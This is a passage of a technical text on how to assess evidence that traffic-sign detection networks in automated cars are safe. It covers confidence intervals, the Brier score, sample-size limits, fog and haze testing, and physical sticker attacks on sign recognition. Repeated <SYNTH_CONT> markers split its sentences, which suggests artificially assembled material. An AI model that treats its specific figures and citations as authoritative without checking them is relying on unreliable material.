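They then tested the network on 12,629 images from the same benchmark, and it classified 98% of them correctly. It misclassified 10 of the 480 construction signs and mistook 10 other signs for construction signs. When Stallkamp and colleagues had 32 people classify the benchmark's test images, the people were right on 98.7% of danger signs, the group that includes construction signs. The network therefore does about as well as people on small cropped pictures.

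The size of the training set needs checking before the result can count as evidence. The paper gives it as 51,840 images, which is the size of the whole benchmark, including the test images. If the network had trained on the test images, the 98% would not show how well it detects signs in new images. The 51,840 figure is probably a mistake, because the paper also reports 1,500 construction signs for training and 480 for testing, which fits the benchmark's usual three-to-one split.

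### From 480 images to a range for the recall

Herd and Burton use Subjective Logic, a calculus for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. It represents confidence in a claim as an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, the formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

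W is a fixed weight, normally 2, that keeps the uncertainty high when there is little evidence. For the construction signs, r = 470 and s = 10, so the denominator is 482. Belief is 470/482 = 0.975, disbelief is 10/482 = 0.021 and uncertainty is 2/482 = 0.004. With 47 signs recognised and one missed, the measured recall would still be 98%, but the uncertainty would be 0.04.

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the true recall is. Its two parameters are the counts plus a share of W, which is normally half for each:

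Beta(470 + 1, 10 + 1) = Beta(471, 11)

The mean is 471/482 = 97.7%. The middle 95% of the curve runs from 96.2% to 98.9%, so a cautious engineer would work with 96%. So far, Subjective Logic gives the same result as a textbook Bayesian calculation that treats every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test.

The paper gives 95.6% to 99.1% as the 95% interval, but those limits enclose 99% of the distribution. Fraunhofer IKS gives a lower limit of 96% in its summary, which is correct for a 95% interval.

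### The discount for calibration

A classifier also reports how confident it is. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the images it rates as 90% likely to show a construction sign, about 90% should show one. Herd and Burton measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (f_i − o_i)²

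Here f_i is the probability the network gives for image i, and o_i is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A construction sign given a probability of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and one given 30% adds 0.49. The sum over the 480 construction signs is 2.148, so the score is about 0.004, where 0 is perfect.

Herd and Burton turn this into a second opinion, with belief 0.995, disbelief 0.004 and uncertainty 0.0002. They then combine the two opinions using an operator called trust discounting. The idea comes from chains of testimony. Agent A has an opinion about some fact, agent B has an opinion about how trustworthy A is, and B accepts A's view only to the extent that B trusts A:

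belief = b_B · b_A

disbelief = b_B · d_A

uncertainty = d_B + u_B + b_B · u_A

Here A's opinion is the recall measurement and B's is the calibration result. Whatever B does not trust becomes uncertainty. The combined opinion is about 0.97 belief, 0.02 disbelief and 0.01 uncertainty, and the lower end of the 95% interval falls to 95.1%, which Fraunhofer IKS rounds to 95%. The paper's figure of 94% is again the lower limit of a 99% interval.

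The uncertainty of 0.0002 also does not follow from the paper's formula, which gives 2/482 = 0.004 for 480 images. Dividing by all 12,629 test images gives 0.0002, which is probably where the figure comes from. With the value for 480 images, the cautious recall would be 94.3%.

### Why the Brier score is a poor discount

Herd and Burton justify the discount by arguing that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so distort the counts used to calculate recall. But the testers compared each answer with a human label, so any wrong answers caused by poor calibration are already among the ten misses. A developer can also change the Brier score without changing the recall, by making the network more or less confident in all its answers while leaving the top-ranked class the same.

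The Brier score is also not a pure measure of calibration. *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the expected score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is the network's ability to tell cases apart. Uncertainty, in this formula, is the Brier score from always predicting the class's frequency. Construction signs make up 3.8% of the benchmark's test images. A program that output 3.8% for every image would be perfectly calibrated on that test but would never single out a construction sign. Its Brier score would be about 0.037, roughly eight times worse than the network's, although the two scores come from different sets of images.

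*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists five common errors, including the belief that a low Brier score means good calibration. In one of the paper's simulations, a model that overstated every patient's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064, while a model that gave the exact probability that each person smoked had a score of 0.168. The badly calibrated model had the better score because osteoporosis was rarer and easier to predict.

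Calculating the score from construction signs alone creates a further problem. Every outcome is then 1, so a network that labelled every image a construction sign with complete confidence would get a perfect score of zero. To measure calibration, the testers would have to include the other signs that the network classified as possible construction signs. The ten misses also count twice, once in the recall and once in the discount.

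The sum of 2.148 also looks too small. When the network misses a construction sign, some other class has a higher probability, so the construction sign's own probability is at most 0.5 and the squared error is at least 0.25. The ten misses alone should therefore contribute at least 2.5. Either the probabilities in the calculation were not the network's ordinary output, or one of the published numbers is wrong.

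An extreme case shows how arbitrary the size of the discount is. Suppose a network recognised every one of a billion construction signs, each with 93.3% confidence. Its Brier score would be (1 − 0.933)² = 0.0045, about the same as in the study. After discounting, the lower end of the 95% interval for its recall would be 99.2%, which still allows for eight misses in 1,000 signs. This is because the discounted uncertainty can never be smaller than the Brier score, and an uncertainty of 0.0045 corresponds to a test with fewer than 450 images. In the study, the discount reduces the 480 images to the equivalent of about 227.

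The discount is therefore a convention. It makes the estimate more cautious, which is usually right in safety work, but the percentage point it removes has no statistical meaning. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further empirical work is needed to establish how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Calibration does matter if the car acts only on detections above a confidence cut-off, but the team can then count the misses at that cut-off and doesn't need a discount.

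### Sixteen signs in thirty frames each

The 480 images are not independent trials, although the Beta calculation treats them as such. According to the benchmark's documentation, Stallkamp and colleagues took exactly 30 images of each physical sign from the video as the car drove past it, and put all images of one sign into the same part of the dataset. The 480 test images therefore show 480/30 = 16 construction signs, and the 1,500 training images show 50.

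Keeping each sign in one part was good practice because it stopped the network from training on one frame of a sign and being tested on the next. But it doesn't make the frames within a part independent, so errors can cluster. In the benchmark's 2011 competition, the winning entry misclassified about 0.5% of the test images, and a single right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of those errors. The sun or the camera had overexposed about half of that sign's images so badly that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared.

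Statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective sample size. For m images per sign and a correlation ρ between the errors on images of the same sign, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With n = 480 and m = 30, and with the measured recall unchanged, this gives roughly:

| Correlation between frames of one sign | Equivalent number of independent images | Lower end of the 95% interval |
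|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 123 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 31 | 86% |
| 1 | 16 | 77% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between misses on the same sign would weaken the evidence more than the whole calibration discount does. The correlation is unknown because the paper does not report which signs the ten misses belong to. If the misses fell on ten different signs, the network recognised each of those signs in 29 of 30 frames, and a tracker would have caught all ten. If they all fell on one sign, the network missed it in a third of its frames, perhaps the early ones, when the car still had time to react.

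Counting by sign is awkward with the benchmark's test set because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the images so that competitors could not guess an image's class from its neighbours. The training images are still grouped by sign, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's benchmark page. A team could hold back some of those groups for testing, but only 50 of them show construction signs.

If recall is counted per sign, the best possible result is 16 out of 16. A network with a true recall of R per sign would achieve this with probability R¹⁶, which falls to 5% at R = 0.83. Even a perfect score therefore supports only a recall of at least 83%, with 95% confidence. If the network missed one sign, this lower bound would be 74%. Both figures assume that the 16 signs are independent, although one camera recorded them all in about ten hours of video, and several may have stood at the same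 roadworks.

### How many signs a safety target needs

The same reasoning gives the size of the test a team would need. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of finding no misses among n independent signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p with 95% confidence, the team needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or approximately n ≥ 3/p

If the detector misses one sign during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

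| Miss rate to rule out | Signs needed with no misses | Signs needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 240 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The first row corresponds to the study's 2% miss rate. To show with confidence that a network misses no more than 2% of signs, a test needs 150 different signs, and the network must detect all of them. The benchmark's test set contains only a ninth as many signs.

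The last row is the provisional target for missed roadworks entries. At one entry per 10 hours of driving, 300,000 entries would take three million hours. A fleet could eventually drive that many hours, but the team would have to restart the count after every retraining unless it could justify carrying over some of the old evidence.

More test data would not show that this network is safe. If it kept missing 2% of signs, a test with 48,000 independent signs would narrow the interval to between 97.8% and 98.0%, which would confirm that the network misses far too many. Herd and Burton agree that 98% is not enough for safety and treat the required level as a separate question.

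### From the test images to the road

All these bounds assume that the test signs are a random sample of the signs the car will meet. Herd and Burton set out what this means in a formula that compares the measured rate with the real one:

N(A and P) / N(A) ≈ Σ p(i) over inputs with A and G / Σ p(i) over inputs with A

N is the number of test images. A stands for the assumptions, such as a working camera and weather within the ODD. P is a property the team can measure, here that the network names the sign correctly. G is the guarantee that matters, such as the car not driving into roadworks. On the right, p(i) is the probability that input i occurs on the road. The paper calls the two sides failure rates, but as written they are success rates.

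The two sides of the "approximately equal" sign differ in three ways. The left side weights every image equally, whereas the right side gives more weight to common situations. P concerns one cropped picture, and G concerns the behaviour of a whole car. The left side is also calculated from a finite sample. The Beta distribution accounts only for the resulting sampling error, and adding more images from the same source does not reduce the other two differences.

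If a share q of the construction signs on the road appears in conditions missing from the test, the true recall can be anywhere from (1 − q) · R to (1 − q) · R + q, depending on how many of those signs the network detects. Here R is the recall in the tested conditions. For example, if R is 98% and 5% of encounters happen at night but the benchmark has no night images, the true recall is between 93% and 98%, whatever the sample size.

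Herd and Burton address the gap by discounting again, this time for incomplete data coverage. They define coverage as the share of combinations of seven features, including time of day, haze, rain and street condition, for which the dataset has an image. Since they did not measure coverage for the benchmark, they tried values from 99.999% down to 90%. The lower end of the range for recall was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

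Real coverage would be lower still. Night is one of the four times of day on their list, so a dataset without night images covers at most 75% of the full set of combinations. With 75% coverage in their formula, the lower end of the 95% interval falls to about 56%.

That result is too crude to use because the coverage measure gives every combination of conditions the same weight. Snow under a clear evening sky counts as much as a dry road at night, which motorway drivers often meet. The discount is still a reason not to quote a recall without naming the test conditions. Weighting the recall by condition, as with the foggy images, works better, provided the test has enough different signs in each condition.

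### Uncertain assumptions and quantitative requirements

Two follow-up papers from the same group extend the method. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) ask what happens if the assumptions are in doubt. They use the same construction-sign example, this time with 500 signs recognised and 10 missed, which gives a cautious estimate of recall of 96.4%.

The safety argument has two branches. The first is that the network recognises construction signs as long as the camera works properly and the weather is within the specification. The second is that, if either assumption fails, another measure detects this and switches the driving function off. There were no measurements for the assumptions, so the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" was translated into an opinion with an expected value of 91%. Nothing was assumed to be known about the backup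 measures, which gives an expected value of 50%. For the claim that the function meets its safety requirements, the result is an expected value of 98% and a lower bound of 89.6%.

The expected value is hard to accept. By the law of total probability, on which the authors model their operator, it should be

0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936

To reach 98%, the 0.5 would have to be about 0.99. The calculation therefore treats complete ignorance about the backup measures as if they worked almost perfectly. If the uncertainty in the final opinion were divided evenly between success and failure, as in the recall calculation, the lower bound would be about 80%. The argument's structure is still useful because the team must state what happens when the camera is dirty or the fog is thicker than the ODD allows.

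In the second paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) examine how to compare a result with a requirement. They say it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements and how to choose suitable target values. They use Subjective Logic opinions about the network and the evidence to work out how confident a team can be that the network meets a requirement.

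The Beta distribution from the recall study can be used to estimate the probability that the detector meets a given recall requirement. If the 480 images are independent, the probability that the true recall is at least 95% is about 99.9%. For a requirement of 97% it is roughly 85%, and for 98%, the measured figure, it is only 37%. These probabilities are more useful to an assessor than a single percentage, because the assessor needs to know how likely the detector is to meet the requirement. But they depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 480 images provide only as much information as 16 independent ones, the probability of meeting even the 95% requirement drops below one half.

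### The dispute over numerical confidence

Burton and Herd (2023) describe a continuing debate about whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for complex camera-based networks. Engineers in that debate disagree about whether to express confidence in such an argument as a number.

The best-known critics, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), reviewed twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Six were in the same family as Subjective Logic, and one of those used Beta distributions together with opinions made of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For nine of the twelve, they found a case in which the technique gave an implausible result. Only two came with any empirical assessment. The usual support was a single worked example with a believable answer, which cannot show that the technique works in other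 cases.

They also worry that decision-makers will assume a number with three decimal places was rigorously calculated, even if somebody guessed the inputs. They recommend testing any new proposal on extreme cases and want further validation before anybody relies on such techniques to release a critical system.

Graydon and Holloway's review is older than Herd and Burton's method, but its objections apply to the method too. The method has one worked example, and it fails the extreme case of the billion recognised signs. Herd and colleagues cite Graydon and Holloway and accept part of their criticism, agreeing that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes.

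In the most detailed reply, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that avoiding numbers has risks too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the confusion contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numbers misled managers before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. They therefore first check that the argument is logically sound and actively look for reasons to doubt it. They estimate probabilities only after this, mainly to find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth its cost.

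They have also stopped using their earlier rule as a general method. That rule multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims or, more cautiously, added up the doubts. With 50 independent claims at 99% each, multiplying leaves 61% confidence and adding the doubts leaves 50%, regardless of the argument's structure. Their new method takes into account why a step has several supporting claims. If two claims cover the same concern in different ways, such as testing and code analysis, confidence can go up. They report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method.

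They distinguish probabilities that are part of the claim itself, such as a failure rate, from probabilities that express how strongly an assessor believes the claim. "The detector misses at most 4% of construction signs" contains the first kind, which a team can test by counting. "We are 90% confident that the test signs represent the road" is a judgement about the evidence. Herd and Burton's discounting combines the two into one range for the recall, so a reader cannot tell how much of the range comes from counting and how much from judgement. If a team reports them separately, an assessor can accept the count and still dispute the 90%.

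Another objection is the amount of work, since an argument for a real product can have hundreds of claims and pieces of evidence. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the effort for three methods at 13 to 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements, provided that software supplies sensible default values. That would be a small part of the work on a safety project. But the estimate assumes an average of five minutes for each piece of evidence, which they chose by intuition. Five minutes is too short to read a benchmark's documentation and discover that 480 images show only 16 signs.

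## Evidence for rain, fog, glare, damage and tampering

Recall measured in dry daylight is not evidence of recall in fog, so Hawkins adds a robustness requirement to the stop-sign example. The mAP of 0.90 must hold across the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

To test the detector, a team lists the triggering conditions that occur in the operational design domain (ODD) and grades the strength of each. It then raises the strength until the detector fails its requirement, and compares that point with the conditions the car will meet. The comparison is the hard part because the team needs to know how often real weather exceeds the strength at which the detector fails.

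### Grading the conditions

Hawkins takes the list of conditions from the operating environment and from the known weaknesses of neural networks. Rain and fog are each rated none, low, medium or high, without units, so two testers could disagree about whether a photograph shows medium or high fog. Measuring visibility in metres and rainfall in millimetres per hour would settle this. Glare is given as an angle in degrees, but the sun's brightness and dirt on the windscreen also affect how badly the sun dazzles a camera.

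The percentage of a sign that is obscured, such as 10% or 50%, doesn't show how much information is hidden, because a branch across the pictogram of a construction sign hides more than one of the same size across the border. People also find the percentage hard to judge. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, trained four networks to sort signs into five levels of obscuration. None correctly classified more than 37% of the signs labelled as 75% hidden, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of neighbouring levels and to subjective labels.

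### The haze test in the stop-sign example

Hawkins expected fog to be particularly difficult for the camera on the target vehicle and tested it with *DeepCert*. The method blends every pixel of a picture with a single haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) · old pixel + ε · haze colour

The haze level ε runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5 the picture keeps half its contrast, and at 1 only a plain coloured square remains. For each picture, the software searches for the level at which the network first gives a wrong answer. It tries 0.5, then 0.75 if the answer was right or 0.25 if it was wrong, and keeps halving the interval. Nine halvings locate this level to within 0.002. Repeating the search for all pictures produces a curve of accuracy against haze. Hawkins reports that the chosen network, "Model 3b", meets the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

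The name suggests that this result may not come from a stop-sign detector. *DeepCert* also has a model 3B, which sorts 32 × 32-pixel crops from the German benchmark into seven speed limits, with 98.4% accuracy on clear images. It has no stop-sign class and does not output bounding boxes, so it has no detection mAP. The shared name does not prove that the result came from this classifier, but a team would need to find out which network the figure describes before reusing it.

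*DeepCert* also shows that such curves can mislead when read class by class. Signs for 50 km/h seemed almost immune to haze because the two most accurate networks classify a plain coloured square as "50 km/h". A network that defaulted to "construction sign" would appear to work perfectly in the thickest fog, but would also report roadworks in every empty grey picture. A haze test therefore also needs pictures without construction signs.

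A network's performance in haze does not predict its performance in other conditions. *DeepCert* simulates harsh light by stretching the contrast. At level 0.5, everything darker than a quarter of full brightness turns black and everything brighter than three-quarters turns white. Model 3A was the best of the six networks over most of the haze range, but 3B coped better with harsh contrast, so a team that chose its network by the haze results alone could pick the wrong one for low sun.

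### Tests and proofs in DeepCert

A test checks individual haze levels, so the network may still fail between them. Formal verification can cover every level in a range, but only for one picture at a time. *DeepCert* passes the network and the haze formula to a program called Marabou, which translates both into a large set of equations and inequalities. Marabou looks for any haze level between 0 and a chosen limit at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If it proves that no such level exists, the network classifies the sign in that picture correctly at every level up to the limit.

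For one picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of animals and vehicles, the binary search put the first error at a haze level of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.072. The network was wrong from there to at least 0.15, right at 0.18, and wrong again at 0.365. The search tested 0.5, then 0.25, then levels between them, so it missed the errors below 0.25. An engineer who saw only the search result would have believed the network safe in about five times as much haze as it was.

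For traffic signs, the proofs cover very little. *DeepCert* applied them to 30 pictures of one speed limit, using its two smallest networks, which classify only 82% and 85% of clear signs correctly. In all 30 cases, the proof and the test gave the same failing level. *DeepCert* tested the more accurate networks, including 3B, but did not prove results for them. Even a proof for all of them would apply only to the haze formula and would not show that real fog follows it.

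### Haze level 0.5 in metres of visibility

The haze in *DeepCert* ignores distance, so converting its level into visibility takes the fog formula in which contrast falls as e^(−βd). Researchers used the same formula, the Koschmieder model, to create Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes with artificial fog, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. Visibility V is roughly 3/β, so the haze level for a sign at distance *d* is

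ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

and a level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 4.3 times the distance to the sign.

| Distance to the sign | Visibility at which the haze level is 0.5 | Haze level when visibility is 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 87 m | 0.45 |
| 40 m | 173 m | 0.70 |
| 80 m | 346 m | 0.91 |
| 160 m | 693 m | 0.99 |

The same test result corresponds to thick fog if the sign is 20 metres away and to fairly light fog if it is 80 metres away. Hawkins requires detection within 80 metres, so "up to 0.5" would mean visibility of about 350 metres or better.

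The formula also gives the distance at which the car would find the sign. If the detector needs half the sign's original contrast and visibility is 100 metres, it finds the sign at 23 metres. A car covers that distance in 0.6 seconds at 130 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 60 km/h, and both times are far too short for a handover. These figures are optimistic because the formula doesn't account for a distant sign also being smaller in the image.

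Hawkins mentions the option of allowing the driving function only up to a certain level of fog. Stating that limit as 350 metres of visibility, rather than as a haze level of 0.5, lets the vehicle team compare it with weather records for the roads in the ODD.

Even the better formula leaves out many effects, including the glow of headlights in fog and droplets on the windscreen. Only tests in real fog can show how much these effects matter, and images for such tests are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real photographs.

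### From a classifier to a detector

A haze test on cropped images of signs doesn't measure how well a system finds signs, which may well be the weaker part. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a two-stage system on video from real drives, with one network to find signs and another to classify them. On unlit rural roads, the mAP for finding signs was only 57%, but the second network still correctly classified most of the signs it received. The losses at night came mainly from the first stage.

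A team can adapt *DeepCert* by applying fog to whole frames, using the distance of each object, and then running the detector as the car would, with the same confidence cut-off. The team should keep the fog constant over a whole approach, so that the sign gains contrast from frame to frame as it would on a real road, and measure the distance at which the tracker confirms the sign. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that research on adverse weather usually reports average precision instead of performance at a fixed cut-off, so the literature will seldom include this distance.

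The proofs are harder to transfer to detectors. A proof about a classifier covers one answer per image, but a detector returns many boxes, and any of them may move, disappear or change class as the fog thickens. Networks that process full frames are also far larger than the two traffic-sign networks to which *DeepCert* applied its proofs.

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Pettersen and Zhu that compares detectors by the average strength at which detection first fails. This average is reasonable for ranking detectors but leaves out too much for a safety requirement, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every sign fails at 0.5 or that half of them fail at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9.

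### The competent human driver

Hawkins wants to show that the network is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than "a competent human driver", but the example includes no measurements of human drivers. It compares the network with a fixed mAP of 0.9, and nothing connects that number to what people see through a windscreen. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) takes the same general approach, deriving reliability requirements for machine vision from what humans can see, so the idea is reasonable, but it needs data on human drivers.

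In the German benchmark, 32 people classified the test images, but they were looking at crops on a screen, not driving. A usable study would put licensed drivers with normal eyesight, who don't know where the signs are, in a moving car or a good simulator and record the distance at which each of them notices a sign. Visibility in the fog would need to be measured. The detector would then be tested on the same approaches at the same speed.

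Mean average precision cannot be used to compare the detector with drivers, because drivers do not draw boxes or rank them by confidence. Both should be measured by their recall at a given distance and their number of false reports. If drivers notice 90% of the signs in time, showing that the detector is at most five percentage points worse would take roughly 450 independent approaches for the drivers and another 450 for the detector, with the usual margins for error, at a single fog density. Testing both on the same signs would reduce the number, but the experiment would still be large and would cover only one of the six conditions.

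The human benchmark also depends on how "competent" is defined, since an attentive driver who slows down in fog sees more signs than an average driver who doesn't. A detector that meets this benchmark may still not be safe enough. If drivers and the detector both overlooked 30% of construction signs in dense fog, the detector would match human performance but fall far short of the provisional target of one roadworks entry in 100,000. In conventional driving, a person who misses the sign is at least watching the road when the lane shifts.

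### How much performance signs lose in bad weather

Published measurements for traffic signs disagree sharply, and most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted.

*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) compares a basic detector with one trained on extra images to which generative AI had added bad weather. The basic detector's score for signs fell by 57% in fog and by 68% at night, while its score for vehicles fell by only 14% in fog. With the extra images, the score for signs in fog rose only from 0.134 to 0.140, well within the stated uncertainty, and the score at night did not change.

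Lazar and colleagues at Qualcomm tested a system that combines a camera and lidar, using more than 2,500 hours of real driving in over 60 countries. Overall, the system missed 0.49% of signs completely.

| Study | Measure for traffic signs | Clear or default | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, detector with extra images | Detection score (higher is better) | 0.338 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
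| *Beyond Benchmarks* | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 (higher is better) | – | – | 61.2% | – | 56.6% (unlit rural roads) |
| Lazar and colleagues | Signs missed (lower is better) | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.44% (heavy) | 0.27% (heavy) | 0.17% |

According to the last row, the system misses fewer signs in heavy snow than in clear weather, and fewest at night. Lazar and colleagues explain that people drive more slowly in bad weather and at night, so the system gets more frames of each sign. Signs also reflect headlights strongly and stand out against a dark background. The night figure may look better than it should, because the people who checked the labels also had trouble seeing distant signs in the dark.

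These results do not show that snow is harmless, because the comparison of ordinary drives mixes weather with speed and type of road. The most relevant result for a motorway feature is that the system missed 1.16% of signs on highways, compared with 0.32% in towns. The share of missed signs also does not measure how early the system detected the others, so a sign first detected at 30 metres counts as a success even though that is too late for a handover. On a separate set of difficult scenes with dense traffic, frequent obstructions and rapid changes of view, the detector and tracker together found only 74% of the signs.

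The results in *Beyond Benchmarks* have a similar weakness, because each condition comes from a different video. Signs appear in 71% of frames from the busy city drive but only 13% of frames from the dark rural road, so part of the difference in scores may come from the roads rather than the light.

Results for other road users should not substitute for missing data on signs. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), one detector of road users lost 0.15% of its score in fog, while other models lost between 16% and 35% in rain or snow, and all of them lost the most at night. Lazar and colleagues found the reverse for signs, where fog was the worst of the common weather types and night was the easiest time of day. Unlike a car, a sign has a reflective face and shrinks to a 10-pixel square at 200 metres.

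The evidence for objects at roadworks comes mainly from simulation. In *A Computer Vision Approach for Autonomous Cars to Drive Safe*, Ahammed, Hossain and Obermaisser (2024) placed cones, barriers and beacons in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and generated 4,500 images. Some had rain, fog or poor daylight, and others had noise and blur to imitate a faulty camera. Their YOLO detector reached an mAP of about 0.97 at an IoU of 0.5 on the validation images. The mAP fell to about 0.7 at stricter IoU thresholds, so many boxes fit the objects only loosely.

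The 0.97 is weak evidence of robustness. Ahammed and colleagues give one score for all conditions together, so readers cannot tell how much fog or noise lowered it. They made altered copies of their images before splitting them into training and validation sets, so versions of one scene could be in both. The separate test set had ten items of each kind. They also cite their earlier study of traffic signs, in which training on degraded images raised precision from 58% to 97.5%, but precision does not measure how many signs the detector missed.

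### Combined conditions

Testing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. If fog halves a sign's contrast and dim light doubles the image noise, the contrast-to-noise ratio falls to a quarter of its original value. The detector may then miss the sign even if it could detect it under either condition alone.

Li and colleagues tested three vehicle detectors on images from KITTI, a German driving dataset. They edited all 7,481 labelled training images to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine strengths. For each detector and each set of conditions, they checked whether the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell below the required 0.65 at any strength.

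| Conditions varied together | Cases tested | Cases with a failure at some strength |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 5 |
| Two | 27 | 19 |
| Three | 21 | 19 |

Testing only single conditions would have shown no failure in two-thirds of the cases. The increase somewhat overstates the interaction between conditions, because a test of fog with rain also includes fog without rain, so it also detects failures caused by fog alone.

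The detectors also differed in bad weather in ways their clear-weather scores did not predict. The detector with the best score on clear images, 0.78, was the only one to fail in medium fog combined with the lowest light. When Li and colleagues used one detector's pattern of failures to predict another's, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they predicted a detector's failures from its own measurements. A team that replaces its network should therefore expect to repeat the weather tests.

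Three conditions at nine strengths each make 729 settings, and the stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations. Li and colleagues reduced the number of tests with a statistical model that estimates the score at untested settings and picks the next test that would most reduce uncertainty. On average, it needed tests at 69 of the 729 settings. In 188 of 190 runs, it then misclassified at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, the detector failed at only six or thirteen settings, and the model missed one in each. Small groups of failing settings are easy to miss, and a safety argument can't dismiss them as rare without data on how often such weather occurs.

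This evidence all comes from edited images, and it is not yet known whether the boundaries hold for real weather on a new route. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a similar result for stop signs, again in the CARLA simulator. Detection failed in the critical range of distances when extreme weather coincided with a tree partly covering the sign. Hawkins's verification images include such combinations, but the haze curve varies only haze, so it cannot show whether the network passes on the combinations.

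### Altered signs and production cars

People also change signs on purpose. Stickers, printed patterns or projected light can make a network misread a sign that any driver would recognise. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) attribute this to brittleness, the same weakness that makes networks fail in bad weather. They are especially concerned about attacks that alter the car's surroundings, because the attacker doesn't need to hack into the car.

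Natural conditions and deliberate tampering need separate tests, even though they may expose the same weakness. In *DeepCert*, some networks that were less robust than others to tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes were more robust to haze. Random dirt is an equally poor substitute for tampering in a test, because an attacker looks for the pattern that does the most harm.

Most research on such attacks used academic networks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods for hiding signs on four recent production cars from major brands. The tests covered 30 combinations of method, car and sign (stop or 25 mph speed limit), with three runs each. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack succeeded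 in all three runs. The success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications.

A likely reason is that many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it has a 0.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 99.9% chance of creating a false one.

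The same arithmetic applies to unintentional errors. A car that stores every detection will miss few construction signs, but mistaking an advertising board for one even once is enough to trigger a handover.

The tests give only limited reassurance. The cars drove at 5 mph in sunshine on top of a car park, so they had far more time to detect each sign than on a motorway. Three failed attempts for a combination are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. None of the signs was a construction sign, and the attackers had no knowledge of the networks inside the cars. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer.

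### Between the safety and security standards

A manipulated sign falls partly under safety standards and partly under cybersecurity standards. ISO 26262 offers little help because nothing in the car is broken. Abrecht and colleagues treat the manipulation as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, as they would fog. But the manipulation is deliberate, and deliberate attacks are the subject of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Many usual security measures, such as encryption and access control, do not help because the attacker never touches the car's electronics.

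*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* proposes analysing safety and security together, starting from one shared description of the perception system. For safety, the analysts identify hazards and rate severity, exposure and controllability, as ISO 26262 prescribes. For security, they list what an attacker might want to compromise, such as the camera data or the network's behaviour, and rate each attack's impact and feasibility. They then compare the resulting safety goals and security measures.

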